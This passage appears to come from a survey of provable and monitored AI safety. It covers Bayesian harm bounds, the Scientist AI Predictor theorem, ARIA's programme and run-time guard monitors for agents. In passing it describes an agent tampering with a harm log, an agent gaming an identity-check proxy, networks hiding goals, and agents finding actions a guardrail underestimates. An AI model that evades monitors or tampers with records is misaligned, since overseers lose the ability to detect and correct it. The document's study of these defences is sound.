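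People who build aircraft controllers write their world models by hand, but few other settings are as well understood. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes having a language model write them. The language model would turn an agent's observations into a PRISM program, a model checker such as Storm would look for violations of the specification, and the language model would then revise the program. To illustrate the danger of an inaccurate world model, Delgrange describes a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe, because the training data contained none of the forklifts that use it. The verifier would have to mark the shortcut as uncertified, so it needs an estimate of how reliable the world model is in each place, as well as the model's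 predictions.

Proving such bounds remains largely a research agenda. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only one, the run-time monitor ProbGuard, is based on probabilistic models.

### A bound that allows for doubt about the world

The shop could have avoided the false conclusion by allowing for the possibility that its error rate was wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a bound that a guardrail could calculate before each action. The guardrail uses many *theories*, each a complete world model that predicts how likely the action is to cause harm.

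Each theory τ has a *prior* probability P(τ), its plausibility before any data. After data D, its *posterior* probability is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the theory gave to the data:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

Suppose a customer whose email address changed eight days ago asks for a refund to a new bank account, and the shop considers three theories about such requests:

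| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of them are genuine | 0.90 | 0.979 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| A fraud ring is using stolen accounts | 0.09 | 0.020 | 1 in 100 | 0.0002 |
| The delivery agent lets thieves change contact details | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 |

The last column adds up to the average prediction, about 1 in 3,300. If the guardrail uses this average and blocks payments with a risk above 1 in 1,000, it allows this one. But if there is a fraud ring, the risk is ten times the threshold.

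Bengio and colleagues' first theorem applies when the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm under that theory, then picks the theory with the highest product. According to the theorem, once there is enough data, the true chance of harm is never higher than the chance under the theory the guardrail picks. In the payment example, this is the fraud ring theory, which puts the chance of harm at 1 in 100, so the guardrail blocks the payment.

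With independent data, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one and remains so. After that, another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does. The theory with the highest product therefore predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The theorem does not give the amount of data required. If the delivery agent is to blame, the true risk is 1 in 10, and the guardrail's figure of 1 in 100 is too low because the shop has not yet seen enough requests.

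Real agents rarely have independent data. Impostors learn from earlier attempts, and the shop never sees the outcome of a payment that the guardrail blocks. The posterior may therefore never settle on the true theory. But Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior. They compare the inverse of the posterior to the price of a share that does not rise on average. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise a buyer could expect to profit by holding the share until it reached that price.

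Their theorem for dependent data uses this lower bound. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. It then uses the highest prediction of harm among the kept theories. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set and the bound holds for every request the agent will ever handle.

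To be 95% confident even if the least likely theory in the table is true, the shop needs an α below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The delivery-agent theory has a posterior of 0.001, so it stays in the set, and the guardrail estimates the payment's risk at 1 in 10.

The bound becomes more conservative as the list of theories grows. With a million equally likely theories, α has to be below 5 in 100 million, so the guardrail must account for theories that the data have made very improbable. Some of these will predict harm from ordinary refunds.

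Both theorems also require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If nobody at the shop thinks of the delivery agent, the theory that includes it is not on the list, and no amount of data can add it. Bengio and colleagues explain that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the listed theories whose predictions of the data come closest to those of the true theory. This helps little when harm is rare, because a theory can predict a million ordinary refunds almost perfectly and still be wrong about the ten harmful ones. A full theory of everything that affects a refund would also be too large to compute with, so Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations.

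The approach can sometimes stop an agent from tampering with the log that records harm, even if it has never done so before. One theory could predict whether harm occurs, and another whether the log will show harm. They make identical predictions until somebody tampers with the log, so data from before then cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

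### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated game. In each round, an agent chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. The reward also varies randomly. If it exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and the agent dies, so the agent has to pursue reward without getting too much. A game lasts at most 25 rounds. There are 1,024 possible lists, each of which corresponds to a theory and has the same prior.

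The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared the two cautious guardrails with one that used the average prediction and an idealized one that used the true theory. Each guardrail blocked actions whose estimated risk of death exceeded a threshold.

The average guardrail prevented all deaths when the threshold was low but allowed many when it was high. The guardrail for dependent data rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and the agent often died. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died and earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as the average guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as cautious as the guardrail for dependent data with a low α.

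These results are discouraging for practical use of the theorem. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005, which is so small that the guardrail blocks nearly every action. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the intermediate values of α that worked reasonably well. With a large α, the guardrail overestimated the risk of most actions but usually underestimated it for actions that had a 50% chance of killing the agent.

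Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when the threshold was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of dying. The shop, likewise, makes about 2,000,000 payments and messages a year, so it would have to block every action with an estimated risk above 1 in 200,000 to be sure of staying within its limit. A cautious guardrail would probably overestimate the risk of many legitimate refunds and block them.

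The game is also small enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly. A useful guardrail would have to estimate them with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Putting the rule into logic

A verifier needs the specification in a formal language, and an ordinary English sentence can have several formal readings. "Pay refunds only to verified customers" could become any of these:

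| Formal reading | What it would permit |
|---|---|
| If a payment occurs, a verification also occurs at some point | Paying first and checking afterwards |
| Before every payment, some verification has occurred | Paying a friend who replies on Tuesday to a thread verified on Monday |
| Before every payment, the recipient has passed the check for that account, in the same conversation, within 30 minutes | Paying a thief who has the customer's phone |

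A verifier could prove that the agent satisfies the first reading, and the shop would have a correct proof of a useless property.

Language models are good at producing formulas with valid syntax but much worse at preserving the meaning. On the planning benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only about a quarter to a third of translations were faithful. They identify specification as the bottleneck for the whole field because of this low rate and because a translation error carries into any later proof. A single sentence like the refund rule is probably easier to translate than a complete planning problem, and newer models may translate better. Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very uncertain.

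Even a faithful translation may capture only a proxy for what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proxy for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. For example, an agent under pressure to complete more refunds could satisfy the proxy "has passed the identity check" by coaching callers through the check, including some with stolen phones.

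Another option is to learn the specification from examples of human choices, but even with unlimited data, different sets of preferences can explain the same choices. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions give different results. Showing the shop the case of the friend who replies on Tuesday would be a good way to expose the second reading.

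### How much of the world a proof can cover

Critics of guaranteed safe AI accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for the harms that matter most. They point out that existing successes cover less than they appear to. For example, NASA engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check covered every legal input to the design, but not the descent through the atmosphere or the possibility of a defective transistor.

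Much of the argument concerns biology. Dalrymple and colleagues give one example of a system that would approve a DNA sequence for manufacture only if it could verify that the risk of harmful use was below a set bound. The system's world model would have to connect molecular structure to disease. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes was a notable achievement, and a human body has trillions of more complicated cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model would need detailed data about the particular body.

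They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker where knowledge is poor. This answers the charge of false precision well, but for DNA, a bound that accounts for the uncertainty might be too weak to use. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. That does not quite follow, because a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of its own plan and can adjust as it goes, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might propose. The AI's knowledge might also exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit.

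Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is valuable because critics can then question specific assumptions. In the refund chain, for example, a critic can ask where the figure of 5 in 1,000,000 came from. But different approaches need different assumptions, and stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true.

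Proponents also stress that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, instead of having to verify existing software. An untrusted AI can do the hard work of finding a proof, and a trusted program of a few hundred lines can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues list tasks that need hardly any world model, such as building a computer that nobcan log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain listed pathogens. Building the synthesiser is much easier than predicting whether an unfamiliar sequence is harmful, because the machine only has to compare sequences with a list.

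The critics largely agree that such proofs are useful, but they object to extending the claim from what a program does to its effects elsewhere. A program might send only ordinary requests and still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, a proof would need a model of that server and every other system the program might contact. For the refund agent, engineers can prove that no payment leaves without a token, but not that the person entering the code is the customer.

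Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He argues that developers who restricted themselves to verified tools instead of building generally capable AI would be unable to compete.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched it in 2024 under Dalrymple to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, in areas such as energy grids, with mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

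In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary abilities. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for this work to tools for modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

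The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains, though existing ones will finish, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid and other infrastructure. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists security funding as still open and several mathematical projects on world models and proofs as continuing. The programme ends in late 2027.

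ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that the original plan was technically impossible. It does bring the programme closer to what its critics thought feasible, because a firewall's specification mostly concerns software and needs a much less extensive world model than an energy grid's. Critics had also pointed out in 2024 that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them, and Ammann's thesis lists this problem as unsolved. The shop has this problem whenever its supplier updates the model, because the proof about the refund chain used error rates measured on the old one.

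## Bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous model

Testing a single model does not reveal how often training produces unsafe ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem intended to bound that probability. The theorem concerns a proposed model, the Scientist AI Predictor, whose data and training should give it no goals of its own. It does not apply to the language models that companies sell today. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first suggested Scientist AI as a safer alternative to building ever more capable agents.

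### How the Predictor would work

The Predictor takes a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, the shop might ask how likely it is that a sofa arrived with a broken leg, given the order record and the customer's message. Ordinary code in the scaffold sends the queries and takes any actions.

Before training, developers would rewrite the data. Measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs would count as facts. Nearly everything else would become a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. The customer's message would become "the customer wrote on 3 March that the sofa arrived with a broken leg", which is true even if the customer is lying. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would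 learn to repeat them, while the Predictor would only learn more about the people who make them. Similarly, the Predictor should learn from text full of human goals and deception without imitating either.

The Predictor still has to estimate whether the claim about the sofa is true. Whenever a record states that someone claimed X, training makes the Predictor treat X itself as a possible explanation and give it a probability. A second component, the Explainer, generates other hidden facts that might explain the message, such as a careless courier or a customer who wants a discount.

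The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero only if the Predictor's answers all match the posterior. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions this broad, so a real Predictor would only approximate it.

Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in it may reward or select a Predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. A forecaster scored on future events has a reason to influence them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past records, so it can't improve its score by making a prediction come true. It can still learn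 to forecast the effects of its own answers when asked about them.

This condition rules out some practices that seem sensible. If the shop puts three Predictors into use and keeps the one that led to the fewest thefts, it has selected for consequences, even though they are good ones. The shop could compare Predictors on old records, but choosing by their results on live requests would violate a premise of the theorem.

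Formally, the condition is a symmetry. When futures share the same past and the starting assumptions treat them as equally likely, training should treat a Predictor the same as a copy with those futures' labels swapped. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where forecasting a move to the right makes that move more likely. A Predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by always forecasting a step towards 5. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot do this, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition does not prevent all steering. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the symmetry is difficult to test from a model's behaviour, and they require it only of the training process because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly violate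 it.

An honest answer can be harmful too, so the Predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise that probability by at least a set threshold, the scaffold withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. The shop could run the same check on its agent's payments, much as Lu and Bengio suggest for software patches.

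### Dangerous Predictors and loss bands

The developer chooses a harmful event, H. For the shop, H might be the theft of money or data from more than 1,000 customers within a year. Bengio and colleagues measure risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, which for a rare event roughly doubles its probability.

A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. Suppose the chance of H is 1 in 10,000 when employees decide every payment, and A_safe is 0.69. A Predictor is then dangerous if using it for the year raises that chance above about 2 in 10,000.

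These probabilities come from the posterior, so a Predictor is "dangerous" if an ideal reasoner with the same data would judge it to be. The definition depends on the Predictor's effect on H rather than its motives, so it treats a Predictor with a hidden goal and one with an accidental blind spot alike if they have the same effect.

A *loss band* contains all the Predictors whose training loss falls within a narrow range, such as 0.30 to 0.31. These Predictors are about equally far from the posterior overall but make their errors in different places. Grouping them by loss lets us consider separately how close training gets to the posterior and whether it favours dangerous Predictors over equally close harmless ones.

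### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses two quantities. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad limits how much training can raise that share. If C_bad is 50, the dangerous share of every band is at most 50 times its starting value, at every step of training. The theorem is then

Pr(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

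The proof takes three steps:

1. Every Predictor is in exactly one band. The chance of a dangerous one is therefore the sum, over all bands, of the chance that training is in that band times the dangerous share there.
2. In each band, the dangerous share is at most C_bad times its starting value, and the starting value is at most R_shell.
3. The sum is thus an average of numbers that are all at most C_bad × R_shell, so it cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

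With invented figures for three bands and a C_bad of 50:

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training, per million | Highest possible share after training, per million | Training runs that end in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 5 | 10% |
| Middle | 1 | 50 | 30% |
| Low | 0.5 | 25 | 60% |

The middle band gives an R_shell of 1 in 1,000,000, so the theorem limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor to 50 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. The weighted average of the third column is lower, about 31 in 1,000,000, but calculating it requires knowing how often training ends in each band. The theorem doesn't require those frequencies because it assumes the worst band.

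Like the Seldonian guarantee, this one applies to the training procedure. One training run in 20,000 might produce a dangerous Predictor, and a developer who has run training once can't tell from the guarantee whether theirs is dangerous. If thousands of shops buy the same Predictor, they are either all safe or all in danger.

Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the limit on C_bad is assumed. Almost all the difficulty is in showing that the product is small. A share cannot exceed 1, so if every band starts with 1 dangerous Predictor in 1,000,000, a C_bad of 1,000,000 is always large enough. With that value, the theorem shows only that the probability is at most 1.

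### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to wear each user down gradually, and the Predictor would have to approve perhaps 100 harmful messages per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share making all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

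Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The figure depends on it almost entirely:

| How the errors arise | Independent errors needed | Share of dangerous Predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each message | 10,000 | 1 in 10^20,000 |
| Together within each user's conversations | 100 | 1 in 10^200 |
| From one blind spot shared by all conversations | 1 | 1 in 100 |

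The last row is plausible. Neural networks generalise, so a Predictor that mistakes slow manipulation for kindness with one user will probably do so with the next. Bengio and colleagues count such a systematic misreading as dangerous, but argue that it would be rare because it would have to fit paraphrases, contradictions and all the other evidence in the data. Their argument is a reason to expect fewer blind spots, but it doesn't justify returning to the bound with 20,000 zeros.

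An appendix replaces the independence calculation with geometry. In the simplest version, a Predictor's deviations from the posterior form an arrow of fixed length in a space with one dimension per query, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 queries matter for H. On average, the dimensions for those queries contain 1% of the arrow's squared length. If H requires 10%, the appendix's formula implies that fewer than 1 in 10^31,000 Predictors are dangerous. If H requires only 1%, about half are. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can fail if harmful deviations lie along directions that the training loss hardly penalises, because a band contains many Predictors that deviate in those directions. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) had already argued that goal-seeking predictors fill an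 exponentially small part of the space of predictors. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that the dangerous share of each band is exponentially small, and they prove this only for the idealised arrow.

Untrained networks are another problem for R_shell. Bengio and colleagues note that a network can start with answers near 50%, which makes it unlikely to call a harmful action safe. This helps if the guardrail uses the risk itself, but their formal rule uses the increase in risk. A Predictor that answers 50% to everything reports no increase, so with any threshold above zero it would let every payment through. It would count as dangerous if it were guarding an agent that proposed harmful payments. Since R_shell is set by the worst band, a band full of such networks would bring it close to 1. The appendix also contains a band-by-band version of the bound, which a developer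 could use to disregard bands that no finished Predictor falls into.

### Why training might not favour them

The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. All Predictors within a band have nearly the same loss, and the consequences of their answers do not affect any part of training. Training can therefore favour the dangerous ones only if danger happens to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the slope or curvature of the loss.

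Such a correlation could be strong even if it is accidental. Among networks with equal loss, training tends to find those that are easy to reach, and the rule "polite messages are harmless" may be easier to learn than an accurate account of manipulation. Every run would then tend to produce a model that misses manipulation in polite messages, even though nobody rewarded that mistake.

The same reasoning applies to a network that develops a goal of its own during training and hides it. Bengio and colleagues reply that H can occur only if the guardrail's answers deviate from the posterior in a coordinated way, whatever happens inside the network, and that such deviations increase the loss. They also expect hidden aims to appear in the Explainer's written reasoning, although they admit that a network may hold beliefs it never puts into words. Their reply is strongest near zero loss, where there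 is little room for deviations of any kind. It is weaker in a band with moderate loss, because a Predictor that is accurate about everything except H may have the same loss as one with harmless errors scattered throughout.

### How someone could refute it

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad in practice. They propose a test that could refute, but not confirm, the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, note which loss bands they end up in, and search those bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim.

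The search is difficult because R_shell describes random networks, which almost never have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest using physicists' methods for sampling rare energy levels. For C_bad, they suggest checking whether slopes, curvature and similar features predict which Predictors within a band are dangerous. Both tests need a substitute for the definition of danger, because the actual definition refers to a posterior that nobody can compute.

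Instead of relying on the theorem, a developer could train many models and count the dangerous ones. By the 3/n rule, 300 training runs without a dangerous Predictor would bound the chance of one at 1 in 100. Developers might be able to afford this for small models, but most could not afford even ten runs for the largest ones. A structural argument would therefore be valuable if its premises held.

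### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover the refund agent's main limit of 10 events a year. A thief needs only one wrong approval to cause an event, and nearly every imperfect Predictor will make some. Bengio and colleagues exclude uncoordinated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The theorem could support a claim about a mass theft that requires thousands of matching errors, but the shop would still need tests and design measures for the ordinary cases.

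They also exclude deliberate misuse, manipulated training data, interacting Predictors, and agents built on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion matters to the shop, whose agent would be an ordinary language model with the Predictor as its guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that in a fully adversarial contest between an agent and an imperfect guardrail, there will always be some way past the guardrail. He hopes to solve this by training the agent and the guardrail together in the same network, with the same kind of guarantees, but the 2026 theorem does not cover such a system.

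Even a perfect Predictor may not be safe enough, because the posterior itself may not meet the limit A_safe. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate condition that developers have to check or assume for each use. If the posterior fails it, the Predictors closest to the posterior will probably fail too, and R_shell will be large in the bands that training aims for.

The posterior could fail because small risks add up. If the effects accumulate, seventy answers that each raise the odds of H by 1% will double those odds. The shop makes 2,000,000 payments and messages a year, so an increase of about 1 part in 3 million from each would double the odds within a year. The posterior may also fail to reflect a hazard that the data do not reveal. The definition of danger relies on the same posterior, so a Predictor that misses the same hazard counts as safe.

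### Outside criticism and missing experiments

Most of the published criticism concerns Bengio's earlier work, but some of it also applies to the new theorem. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines the 2024 Bayesian bound and the 2025 proposal. It argues that such guarantees hold only inside a boundary, and that checking the boundary requires the knowledge the guarantee was supposed to provide. The new theorem is open to a version of this objection, because its premise that training does not favour dangerous Predictors is close to its conclusion. Still, splitting the conclusion into two quantities gives critics something specific to dispute. The essay also argues that no theorem about training can stop people from adding a scaffold that pursues goals. The 2026 design includes a scaffold with a guardrail, but Bengio acknowledged in the interview that somebody could remove the guardrail.

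*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system which only observes cannot reliably tell causes from correlations, and that it will fall behind systems that run their own experiments. If it cannot tell them apart, the Predictor would be a poor guardrail, since its job is to predict what an action will cause. Bengio answers that the training data can include records of actions by people and agents, along with the results, and that a scaffold could choose experiments under the guardrail's supervision. This answer is reasonable for familiar actions like refunds, where the shop has years of records, but less convincing for actions that nobody has tried.

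Bengio said in the interview that the training he proposes would make a harmful outcome "astronomically unlikely". The paper is more careful. It proves the inequality and argues, without proof, that its right-hand side is small. It reports no experiments, and it specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing so. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the result "not an absolute guarantee" and proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

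Bengio said the theorem would probably not apply to the early systems. Its guarantee requires training from scratch, and LawZero cannot afford to do that for a state-of-the-art model. He therefore plans to start with small models and with existing language models that LawZero would train further on rewritten data. He expects these to be more honest than current models and useful as guardrails, but if the shop bought one, it would have to judge it by its test results, like any other model.

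## Monitoring and blocking actions at run time

A guardrail can prevent harm only if the scaffold consults it before acting, whether it is a Scientist AI Predictor or ten lines of ordinary code. Most run-time monitors therefore work inside the agent's loop:

1. The model proposes an action, and the scaffold holds it back.
2. The monitor examines the action, and often the conversation and earlier actions too. It compares them with rules or estimates the risk.
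3. The monitor allows the action, blocks it and tells the model why, asks a person, or stops the task.
4. If the action goes ahead, the scaffold carries it out and gives the result to the model, which proposes the next action.

The payment tool that requires a token also blocks actions, but it checks only facts that software can establish with certainty. A monitor can also assess vaguer questions, such as whether a conversation looks like fraud, but it will miss some bad actions and flag some good ones.

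Suppose the shop has not built the token and uses the original agent from the refund chain, which attempts 143 wrong payments a year. A monitor that catches 94% of them lets about 9 through. That is within the limit of 10, but leaves room for only one email to the wrong person. The shop also has to show that the 94% figure is correct. If it stages 100 attempts at wrong payments and the monitor catches 94, the true miss rate could still be as high as 11.5% at 95% confidence, which would let through about 16 wrong payments a year.

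### Enforcing rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules that the scaffold enforces. For the refund agent, one rule might be:

```
rule @check_recipient
trigger PayRefund
check
  !has_passed_identity_check
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the scaffold consult the rule, in this case a call to the payment tool. The "check" part lists one or more conditions, each a short function that returns true or false. The exclamation mark means "not". If all the conditions are true, the scaffold does what "enforce" specifies. A change in the agent's surroundings or the agent's attempt to finish can also trigger a rule.

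When an action breaks a rule, the scaffold can stop the task, ask the user for approval, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan again. In Wang and colleagues' example, an assistant about to send money to someone outside the family asks its owner to confirm. The refund agent's user is the customer, so the same setting could let a thief approve the payment. The shop would have to ask an employee instead.

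Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent and a simulated household robot. The coding agent received risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files, and the rules intercepted more than 90% of its unsafe programs. Human reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. With the rules in place, the robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions, down from as many as 79% in some categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds.

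Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so these results show that rules work well against hazards known in advance. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules after seeing a tenth of the examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Another was too broad and banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

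### Predicting a violation

A rule against collisions is of little use if it takes effect when the car can no longer stop. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, try to give earlier warning with a Markov chain like the one for the refund agent, except that they learn the probabilities from records of the agent's behaviour. In one of their examples, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method works as follows:

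1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination is an *abstract state*, which leaves out everything else about the house.
2. The developers record runs of the agent and count its moves between states. In the example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 cases, so this move gets a probability of 17%.
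3. A model checker calculates, for each state, the probability that the agent will never reach the unsafe one.
4. At run time, the monitor intervenes if this probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.86, for example, it might add a warning to the model's prompt or halt the agent.

The researchers tested the monitor on a household agent based on GPT-4o mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
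|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halts the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halts the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents nearly all unsafe behaviour, but largely because it stops the agent from doing its tasks. Warning the agent instead keeps it much more useful but allows five times as much unsafe behaviour.

The monitor was also tested in a driving simulator, with software that does not use a language model. It gave a warning before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but the warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%. Each check took about 100 milliseconds in the driving tests and under 50 milliseconds in the household tests, where the monitor looked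 up probabilities it had calculated in advance.

A customer writing to a refund desk would not notice such a delay. The shop would have more trouble with the statistics, because wrong payments are much rarer than unsafe behaviour in these tests. A useful monitor would have to distinguish a conversation with a 1 in 100 risk of a wrong payment from one with a 1 in 10,000 risk. ProbGuard learned each chain from only 30 runs. The paper calculates that certifying a chain's accuracy would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the setting and the type of guarantee, and even then the estimate could be off by ten percentage points.

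Moves that have never been observed also cause difficulties. For household agents, every possible move is counted as if it had been observed one extra time, so that none has a probability of zero. If the refund agent has been in a state 30 times, has two possible next states and has never paid out wrongly, the estimated probability of a wrong payment is 1 in 32. The shop would need far more data before such estimates became realistic.

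The choice of abstract states also matters. Unless the shop includes the number of failed codes in the state, it puts an honest customer who mistypes a code once in the same state as an impostor who has failed five times. The researchers acknowledge that their accuracy guarantee does not cover mistakes in this choice.

### Guard models and whole trajectories

Someone using rules or Markov chains must decide in advance which facts matter. A *guard model* can make more of that judgement itself. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines it as a separate model specialised for safety that assesses another model's inputs or outputs without changing that model.

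Many guard models were designed for chatbots and evaluate one exchange at a time. To test such a guard on agents, *AgentDoG* (2026) gives it each exchange separately and counts the run as unsafe if the guard flags any exchange. Its own guard receives the whole *trajectory*, the record of messages, actions and results, and checks whether the agent did anything unsafe. The difference would matter if a customer changed the email address on an account and asked for the order history three messages later. A guard given only the second request would have no basis for flagging it.

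The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) can evaluate a trajectory before it finishes as well as after. For an unfinished trajectory, it uses the history so far and the next proposed action, so there is still time to block that action. It reports separately whether there is a source of risk, such as hidden text in a receipt, and whether the agent is acting unsafely. An agent that reads the hidden text and ignores it is behaving correctly, so its operator would not want to block it.

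Guards also have to be fast enough to check every step. *ToolSafe* (2026) criticises some earlier systems because their elaborate reasoning makes them impractical for step-by-step checking. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses small models trained on about 1,000 selected examples, and reports that they reduced unsafe results when monitoring agents live.

The record of a run may not show what the agent changed. In *SCOUT*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a screenshot can show a command to change a file's permissions without showing whether it worked. Their verifier lists what could go wrong in the task, then inspects the computer after the agent has finished. It judged 76.4% of runs correctly on one safety benchmark. The best verifier that relied on screenshots alone scored 70.0%, and the best one that could inspect the computer without first listing the risks scored 52.8%. These results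 suggest that access to more evidence doesn't help much unless the verifier first identifies what to look for.

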